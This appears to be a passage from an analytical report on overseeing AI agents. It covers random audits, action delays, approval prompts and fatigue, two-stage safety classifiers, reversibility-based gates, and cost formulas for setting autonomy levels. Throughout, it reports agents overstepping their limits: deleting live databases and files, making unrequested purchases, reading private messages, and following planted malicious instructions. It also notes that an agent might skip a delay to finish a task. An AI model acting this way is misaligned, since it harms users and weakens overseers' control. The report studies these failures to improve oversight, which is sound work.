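Checking a random sample would catch the mistake sooner. A reviewer who checks one refund in every hundred will check about one an hour and find a wrong one after 100 hours on average. By then the firm has lost about $8,000 instead of $57,600. At $6 a review, the checks cost $4,320 a month, so they pay for themselves if such a fault occurs at least once every 11 months. This assumes that the reviewer recognises the mistake and stops the agent.

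In a canary release, a firm gives a new version of its software a small share of the work before giving it the rest. If a new refund agent handles 5% of refunds, it makes about 36 mistakes in 30 days instead of 720, and the loss falls to $2,880.

A canary release saves less when detection depends on the number of mistakes rather than on elapsed time. If the reviewer checks one refund in a hundred, the agent still makes 100 mistakes on average before the reviewer sees one, and at the canary's slower pace that takes 2,000 hours. The firm does better if it checks all five of the canary's refunds each hour. It then finds the first mistake after about 20 hours and spends about $600 on reviews.

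Customer reports cost the firm little to collect, but they come late. Salesforce, which sells software for running and monitoring agents, says its clients often learned that an agent was failing from support tickets and angry emails, after the damage was done. Customers also don't report most undeserved refunds.

Agents can report their own mistakes too, as the two Claude agents did. Staff should treat such a report as an alarm but check its details, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data.

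After staff notice the first mistake, they still have to find the others. To do that, they need a record of what each tool call changed, and many firms may not have one. A newer Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that the software frameworks used to build agents don't consistently produce the records that monitoring requires. Without those records, the refund firm might spot one wrong refund on the first day and still be unable to trace the others.

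### When a delay is worth its cost

A firm can also give people more time by making the agent's action wait before it takes effect. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead wrongly, and s the chance that someone notices and cancels it during the delay. If each hour of waiting costs w and the delay lasts D hours, it is worthwhile when

p × s × L > w × D.

This assumes that cancelling costs nothing. For the hypothetical deletion, p is 0.001 and L is $500,000 without a backup. Suppose the owner has an 80% chance of noticing within 24 hours, and each hour of waiting costs $0.10 in storage. A 24-hour delay then saves an expected $400 and costs $2.40. With a tested backup, L falls to $2,000 and the delay saves only $1.60, which is less than it costs. A delay is therefore most useful to a firm without a good backup.

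The formula also helps to set the length of the delay. If the owner is equally likely to notice in any hour, and takes m hours on average, the chance of noticing within D hours is 1 − e^(−D/m). The delay with the largest net saving is

D = m × ln(p × L / (m × w)).

Waiting is worthwhile only if the expected loss, p × L, is greater than m × w, the cost of waiting for one average detection time. An 80% chance of noticing a mistake within 24 hours corresponds to an m of about 15 hours. The best delay is then about 87 hours without a backup and about four hours with one, though the four-hour delay saves a net of only seven cents.

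The same test can set a limit for refunds. Suppose a nightly check catches 90% of wrong refunds and a day's wait costs $1 in customer annoyance. Holding an $80 refund saves 0.01 × 0.9 × $80, or $0.72, so the firm should pay it at once. Holding a refund is worthwhile only above about $111. But if nobody examines refunds until the end of the month, a one-day hold will catch hardly any mistakes.

For the recommender, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent per recommendation, so almost any delay would cost more than it saved.

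Railway introduced a delay for deletions after the PocketOS incident, according to Particle.news. Such a delay helps only if the owner learns of the deletion before the delay ends. If the database keeps running in the meantime, nothing looks wrong, so the owner needs a message about the pending deletion. If the database goes offline immediately, customers will soon complain and staff can restore it, but the outage has already begun. A message avoids that outage, provided somebody reads it. The agent's credentials must also not let it skip the delay, since it might do so to finish its task.

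Some actions can't wait for a person to check them. Suppose a customer reports a stolen card. If the report is genuine, the thief will spend $400 in the next hour unless the bank freezes the card. An unnecessary freeze costs $15, and the bank can lift it within minutes. Even if only one report in ten is genuine, an hour's delay costs an expected $40, while freezing the card immediately costs at most $15. The bank should freeze the card first and have someone check the report afterwards.

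## Do approval checks catch the costly mistakes?

An instant payment to a stranger or a deletion without a backup needs a check before it happens, unlike a card freeze. The usual check shows a person each proposed action and asks them to approve or reject it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, whose users answer such prompts often.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

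Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or they may find more in them to disagree with.

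Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

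| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors were unrelated to the classifier's. Adding a tester behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

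The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline, called approval fatigue, explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made the classifier the default for most plans. The testers worked in an artificial environment, knew they were being evaluated and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer whose live database is at risk may read the prompts more carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading prompts, but notes that the classifier still misses 11% and wants more independent confirmation of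 Anthropic's safety results.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a language model graded the harm, and users chose which check to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

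People did better in two independent studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions in about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's instructions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The table shows the results for people who saw an ordinary prompt for every action.

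| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and some of the extra actions in Yan's study were probably welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, people may check more carefully when they have just seen a bad request. Dangerous requests are rare in most firms, so Anthropic's low figure may be the better guide to everyday review.

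### Asking too often, and asking less

People who get too many prompts also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports, found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on files.

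Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, the capacity, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 60% by the 45th review. A language model scored the risk of 125 actions, and Turan varied how many of them went to the reviewer.

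| Reviews before tiring | Share sent for review at the safest setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through if every action is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending every action for review is less safe than letting the lowest-risk ones through without review. This result follows from an assumed curve for reviewer fatigue, which Turan did not fit to data from real people. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, unlike Anthropic's testers.

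Results from a second group in Yan's study suggest that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Before the simulated day began, the 35 people in this group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only 40% of the extra actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an extra action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who had to approve every action approved the same kind of request 40% of the time. Yan did not establish why the rates differed. Some of the rule-setters joined after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

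### What the prompt shows

Sometimes even a careful reviewer can't tell from the approval prompt that an action is wrong. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A few steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The reviewer sees an approved recipient and a normal-looking file name.

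They tested four versions of the prompt, each with 20 people.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

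Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the short description and rejected slightly more of the harmless requests.

### A classifier with two stages

Anthropic launched its classifier, called auto mode, on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it works in two stages. In the first, a language model gives a one-word verdict on an action and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same information and reasons before deciding. Because the second stage sees only flagged actions, it can reduce wrong blocks but cannot catch dangerous actions that the first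 stage missed.

| | Wrong blocks | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Wrong blocks | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 850 | 0.66 |
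| Both stages | 40 | 1.70 |
| Difference | 810 fewer | 1.04 more |

The second stage avoids 810 wrong blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. It is therefore worth using if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 wrong blocks (810 divided by 1.04). That threshold would rise to about 7,800 wrong blocks if the agent attempted only one dangerous action per 10,000 harmless ones, and fall to about 78 if it attempted 100. Anthropic has not published the actual rate.

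The miss rates are also uncertain because Anthropic measured them on only 52 real dangerous actions, whereas it measured wrong blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. A miss rate of 17% is about nine of the 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The second stage added only five or six misses. Given this sampling error, the break-even in the example could be anywhere from about 375 to 1,700 wrong blocks.

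Anthropic describes the classifier as a substantial improvement over running the agent without checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why a wrong block can be cheap

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job, so a wrong block usually leads to one more attempt. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests several gates in a system that rolls back the blocked command and then likewise gives the agent the reason.

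OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can work without asking. The gate reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

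Anthropic's second stage is harder to justify when wrong blocks are cheap. Suppose, with invented costs, that each wrong block leads to another attempt that uses five cents of computing. Then 780 wrong blocks cost $39, and the second stage is worth using only if a missed danger costs less than $39. Deleting a live database costs far more. If a person had to deal with each wrong block at $6, the second stage would be worth using for missed dangers costing up to $4,680.

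However, too many wrong blocks will interrupt the task instead of just making the agent try again. Claude Code calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. If 8.5% of harmless actions are blocked, they alone would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 after about 235 checks, compared with 5,000 checks at 0.4%. A strict gate would therefore interrupt long tasks repeatedly, and users might switch it off. A firm could avoid much of this by skipping the second stage only for the few tools that can do expensive damage.

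### Rules that nobody stated

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Misses are far more common when requests are vague. In an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) found that Anthropic's gate missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

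In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same set of requests to investigate why. In one request, the user asks an agent to delete old test files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but it proposes deleting another person's and the gate approves. Of the 143 actions that went beyond what was allowed, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output.

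They then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could change, and ran the same actions through the gates again.

| Product | Missed dangers, before and after | Wrong blocks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas Anthropic's second stage reduced one but increased the other. Changing the cut-off can reduce wrong blocks or missed dangers only by increasing the other, but new information can reduce both. Using a stronger model as the gate did not help in the same way. It missed slightly more dangers in Codex and Qwen Code. It missed fewer in Claude Code, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the software treats as a block. Wrong blocks in a separate set of 224 permitted actions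 then rose from 23 to 134.

The added sentences also improved the agents' own behavior. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none of them proposed an action that went too far. However, Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, whereas a firm writing its own will probably forget some.

Codex's gate still approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In 15 of those cases, its stated reasons included that the action was reversible, limited or small. A mistaken action does less harm if it is easy to reverse, but that doesn't show that the user wanted it.

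### Blocking whatever can't be undone

A gate can also depend only on whether an action can be undone, regardless of what the user wants. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *POLAR*. For each simulated firm, a person writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. The software then places the effects in one of five tiers and gives them a score from 0 to 1.

| Tier | What can be done about the effect | Score |
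|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses it exactly | The author's confidence in the entry, up to 1 |
| T2 | It is reversible while a stated condition holds | The same confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for it at some loss | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | Nothing, because the action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | Nothing, because the effect is outside the system, as with a sent email | 0 |

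Before the agent makes a change, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or if there is no complete sequence. For example, a T3 step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, but with a loss of 0.2 it scores 0.76 and the change is blocked. Any T4 or T5 step reduces the sequence's score to zero.

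Scoring by the weakest step makes sense for permanent effects, because reversible steps can't make up for an irreversible one. It works less well for partial losses, because they add up. Three steps that each lose a tenth of the money would get the same score as one such step.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, the second version of the customer service test. The table shows the average task reward (from 0 to 1) without the gate, then with it. The last two models did best on airline and retail tasks without the gate.

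| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

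Reward rose in only eight of the 18 model-domain pairs, and it fell in five of the six pairs for the last two models. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's reward dropped by more than half. The gate blocked 150 of that model's attempts to return delivered items and 103 of its attempts to exchange them. A return is hard to reverse, but many customers contact a shop to make one.

This over-blocking probably results from the design. POLAR's score reflects only how recoverable an action is, so a return that the customer requested gets the same score as one that the agent misunderstood. The score also leaves out the harm of denying the customer a refund. The gate therefore does the most damage when agents usually choose the right action. The classes in the replay of recorded runs had a similar weakness, since they hardly reduced pauses in harmless work.

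The gains on airline tasks may not come from the reversibility analysis either, because a gate that blocks every change can pass any task in which the right outcome is to change nothing. In one variant, Kang and colleagues counted a change as recoverable only if another tool could exactly reverse it. No airline tool has such a reversal, so the gate blocked nearly every change, but Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087. It rose by 0.080 in a separate run with the full set of recoverable tiers.

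Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the gate prevented. Task reward, like accuracy, treats all failures the same, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking gets the same score as one that fails to make a booking. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, so its rate of wrong blocks is also unknown.

An approval check can reduce losses even while it lowers reward. As an invented example, suppose a wrong cancellation costs $500, an unfinished task costs $20, and each agent attempts 100 tasks.

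| | Completed | Left unfinished | Wrong cancellations | Average reward | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.60 | $5,600 |
| With the gate | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | $1,000 |

A firm that looked only at the reward would remove the gate and lose an extra $4,600.

In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues measured harm and completed work separately. Their gate tracks which data went into each file and compares the agent's next action with the user's instructions. In 120 runs with planted malicious instructions, a Llama 3.1 8B agent did something forbidden in 52 runs without the gate and 6 with it. In 120 harmless runs, the agent completed 104 tasks without the gate and 100 with it. The runs used only 24 attack templates, and the gate had a complete record of the agent's actions, which many firms would not have.

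Unlike POLAR's figures, these can be used to calculate a break-even point. If one run in 100 were malicious (an invented rate), then over 10,000 runs the gate would prevent about 38 forbidden actions and stop about 330 harmless tasks from being completed. It would be worth using if a forbidden action did more harm than about nine unfinished tasks.

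## How much autonomy should each action get?

A bank should set its support agent's autonomy separately for each action, because actions differ in how often they go wrong, how much a mistake costs and whether staff can undo it. It can choose each level by comparing the cost of checking the action with the losses that checking prevents.

### The review rule

Let e be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, L the loss from one wrong action, s the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, and c the cost of one review, including the delay. Without review, each action has an expected cost of e × L. With review, the bank pays c every time and still loses L on the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + e × (1 − s) × L. Review is cheaper when

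e × s × L > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of payments are wrong, each wrong payment costs $2,000, a reviewer stops half of them, and each review costs $7. Review then saves an expected $10 per payment, so it is worth the $7. If a wrong payment cost only $1,000, review would save an expected $5, which is less than it costs.

Fast detection and easy reversal reduce L, but halving the error rate reduces the benefit of review as much as halving L does. Two equally reversible actions may therefore need different levels of autonomy if the agent gets one wrong far more often.

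The bank has four levels to choose from:

- act alone: the agent carries out the action and nobody routinely checks it
- act and report: the agent carries out the action and notifies someone who can undo it
- act after approval: the agent waits until a person agrees
- only draft: the agent prepares the action, and a member of staff checks the facts and carries it out.

Reporting an action afterward costs less than requiring approval because nobody has to wait, but a report can't help recover the loss if the action is irreversible. If e is the probability of a mistake and L is the loss from one that isn't caught in time, the expected cost of acting and reporting is r + e × [(1 − s) × L + s × R], where r is the cost of a report, s is the share of mistakes that staff catch in time because of it, and R is the remaining loss from each of those.

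The next table gives invented figures for the support agent's five actions, with deletion listed twice.

| Action | Error rate | Loss per mistake | Loss if a report catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about fees | 1% | $20 | $5 |
| Refund a $30 fee | 5% | $30 | $5 |
| Recommend a two-year savings account | 8% | $600 | $10 |
| Send $2,000 to a new payee | 1% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Delete a record without a backup | 0.5% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
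| Delete a record with a tested backup | 0.5% | $400 | $100 |

Suppose also that a report costs $0.50 and catches 60% of mistakes, an approval costs $7 and catches 50%, and having staff work from a draft costs $30 and catches 90%. Reports and approvals catch only 20% of bad recommendations, however, because the person checking doesn't know the customer's plans. Staff working from a draft can ask about them.

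| Action | Act alone | Act and report | Act after approval | Only draft | Cheapest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | $0.20 | $0.61 | $7.10 | $30.02 | Act alone |
| Refund a fee | $1.50 | $1.25 | $7.75 | $30.15 | Act and report |
| Recommend an account | $48.00 | $39.06 | $45.40 | $34.80 | Only draft |
| Send $2,000 | $20.00 | $20.50 | $17.00 | $32.00 | Act after approval |
| Delete, no backup | $100.00 | $100.50 | $57.00 | $40.00 | Only draft |
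| Delete, with backup | $2.00 | $1.60 | $8.00 | $30.20 | Act and report |

The recommendation needs more human work than the deletion with a backup. Its autonomy level is also sensitive to the error rate. If the agent gave bad recommendations less than 7% of the time, acting and reporting would be cheaper than drafting.

### Changing the level without changing the model

The model and its error rate are the same in both deletion rows. Adding a tested backup moves the action from "only draft" to "act and report" and cuts its expected cost from $40 to $1.60. A bank that deletes 1,000 records a year would save $38,400, less the price of the backup. Without a backup, the model's error rate would have to fall from 0.5% to below 0.07% before the agent should delete records alone.

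A spending cap has a similar effect on payments. Rearranging the review rule gives the largest payment that the agent should send alone:

L = c / (e × s).

With the figures above, this is 7 / (0.01 × 0.5), or $1,400. Payments between $1,400 and $5,750 should wait for approval, and staff should make larger payments themselves.

The cap depends on what share of mistakes the reviewers stop. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers stopped the same share of payment mistakes, approval would not be the cheapest level for any payment, because it would add cost and leave most mistakes in place. The agent should then send payments of up to about $3,300 without approval, and staff should make larger payments themselves.

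A cap on single payments also leaves gaps. A fraudster who knows the limit can send invoices just below it, which would raise the error rate for the payments that nobody checks. The agent could also send ten payments of $1,400 by mistake. The bank therefore needs a second cap on the daily total. Ordinary software should enforce both caps, because a model that is only instructed to observe them may not follow them.

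### Published schemes for setting autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Reversibility does not define any of these levels. An agent at the approver level asks its user to sign off on "consequential actions", but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent may struggle to identify them. One test is the review rule, under which an action is consequential enough for approval if e × s × L is greater than c.

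Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools. Testers would first run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it completed enough tasks. This procedure measures how often an agent fails, but not how much harm the failures do. An agent that completed 99% of its tasks alone could qualify for the top level even if it wrongly deleted records in the other 1%.

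Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes more use of reversibility in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), issued in January and revised in May. The framework lists reversibility as one of five factors that affect how much harm an agent can do. The others are the field the agent works in, its access to sensitive data, its access to outside systems, and the range of things it can change. The framework also notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

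IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions. Applied literally, this would require someone to approve a $5 payment, which the review rule would not justify at any plausible error rate. However, IMDA also suggests letting users set their own limits, for example by requiring approval only for purchases above a certain amount.

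One of IMDA's case studies describes an approach similar to the four levels above. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with a later audit of a sample |
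| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos reasons that mistakes in the first group do no lasting damage because staff can reverse every action. That is doubtful for access requests, because staff can withdraw access from the wrong person but can't take back files that person has already copied. Waghmare and Sufi list access changes among the actions that need approval every time. The case study doesn't report how often the Dayos agent made mistakes.

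European law treats reversibility differently, as part of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's oversight rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much.

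Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set different levels of oversight for reversible and irreversible actions. Its most specific check before an action applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 14 also gives overseers the power to reverse an output, but this is of little use for an instant payment, which the bank can't recall.

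Reversibility does appear in Article 7, which sets out how the European Commission may change the list of high-risk uses. One criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. So European law uses reversibility to help decide which systems need oversight, but not which of their actions a person must approve.

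These oversight duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review notes that credit assessment is in the first group. A bank's agent that judges loan applications would come under Article 14 in December 2027, while one that only refunds fees probably would not. Systems in use before the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

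Developers set their own confirmation rules too, usually by type of tool. IMDA describes the defaults in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. The agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact websites. Approval to edit files lasts one session, but approval of a command can last the whole project, even though a command may do more damage. To limit this risk, CodeBuddy requires approval again if a later command looks suspicious.

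### What operators allow now

Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls gives a rough picture of current practice. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a person involved, 0.8% (about 8,000) as irreversible, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

The 73% is an upper bound because, when Anthropic checked some of the classifications, Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none but was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved. The three percentages also don't show how the groups overlap, so all 8,000 irreversible calls could be among the 27% with no person involved.

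The 0.8% figure is a share of calls rather than tasks, so a coding task with 200 file edits counts 200 times, while a customer service task that ends in one irreversible email may count only three or four times. Anthropic also couldn't link calls from the same task, so it couldn't identify harm that came from several reversible calls together. Some of the calls were probably tests. The study covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and practice may have changed since.

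People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic saw a related pattern in Claude Code, where new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

This suggests that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work for code, because a programmer can test it and restore the previous version. Watching would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or take another form where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

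Anthropic argues from these results that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because doing so adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from fewer such requirements, but the review rule supports its conclusion for most actions. The rule doesn't support dropping approval for large payments.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, so a bank shouldn't rely on these pauses in place of a gate.

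### How an agent can earn autonomy

A bank can give an agent more autonomy as its record improves. Suppose the agent has made n decisions without a mistake. If its true error rate is e and its mistakes are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − e)^n = 0.05.

For large n, this gives e ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 decisions without a mistake, the bank can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%.

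The table applies this bound to the support agent, using the same invented costs.

| Change in autonomy | Error rate required | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 fees without reporting them | Below 3.3% | 90 |
| Send $2,000 payments without approval | Below 0.7% | About 430 |
| Delete records alone without a backup | Below 0.07% | About 4,300 |

A busy bank could collect 90 refund decisions in a morning. But if it deletes ten records a week, the third trial would take more than eight years. The bank would replace the model long before then, and the new model would have no track record. A short trial can't rule out rare disasters, so a bank that wants its agent to delete records soon should buy a backup.

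The agent whose script deleted up to 48,218 files had a record of ten tasks without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

The record must include what the agent proposed, not just what happened after a reviewer corrected it. Reviewers also miss mistakes, and if they catch only half and nobody discovers the rest later, the bound doubles to 6/n. The trial cases must also be typical, because 430 payments to familiar landlords are little evidence of how the agent would handle a forged invoice.

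A bank can grant some autonomy before a trial ends. If it replaces e in the cap formula with 3/n, where n is the number of clean payments so far, the cap becomes c × n / (3 × s). With the invented review costs, that is $4.67 per clean payment, so the agent could send payments of up to $467 without review after 100 clean payments and up to $1,400 after 300. The bank should still check some of the larger payments, since the agent may make different mistakes on those.

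### Reversible actions that still do serious harm

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to autonomy because it ignores the harm a mistake does before it is fixed. Suppose an agent wrongly freezes a customer's account on Friday evening and staff restore it exactly on Monday. Over the weekend, the customer couldn't buy medicine or pay the rent. The review rule accounts for this harm if L includes it, whoever suffers it.

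Small mistakes can also add up until staff can no longer reverse them quickly. Suppose 20 employees can each unfreeze a card in five minutes. Together they can unfreeze 240 cards an hour, so one wrong freeze is a nuisance. If a fault freezes 20,000 cards, the last customer waits more than 83 hours. The bank can prevent this by limiting the agent to 200 freezes an hour, which staff could reverse in 50 minutes. The right limit depends on how fast staff can repair mistakes, even when each mistake is minor.

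Steps that are safe alone may be dangerous together. A thief could ask the support agent to change the phone number on an account, send a passcode to the new number, and then make a payment below the cap. Each request would pass if checked separately, because staff can easily reverse the change of number, the passcode alters nothing in the bank's records, and the payment is small enough for the agent to send on its own.

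The bank can make the level of autonomy depend on earlier steps, for example by requiring approval for any payment within a week of a change of phone number. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi's gate becomes stricter about outgoing calls once the agent has read data. But someone has to think of each dangerous combination of steps in advance, and a long task has many. Long tasks also give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 18%.

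Labels can also be wrong. Suppose the backup for deleted records sometimes fails, and a wrong deletion then costs the full $20,000. Acting and reporting is still cheaper than waiting for approval as long as the backup fails less than about 13% of the time. A bank can find out whether its backups meet that standard by testing them regularly. Untested labels deserve less trust, since Sufi's review moved 30 of the 31 tools labelled restorable to another class.

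A reversibility label may also become wrong when the tool or its surroundings change. Anthropic points out that the same agent has access to different data, with different stakes, on a company laptop than on a personal phone. A firm should therefore assume that a label holds only for the installation where it was tested, and retest it whenever that installation changes.

### Keeping options open

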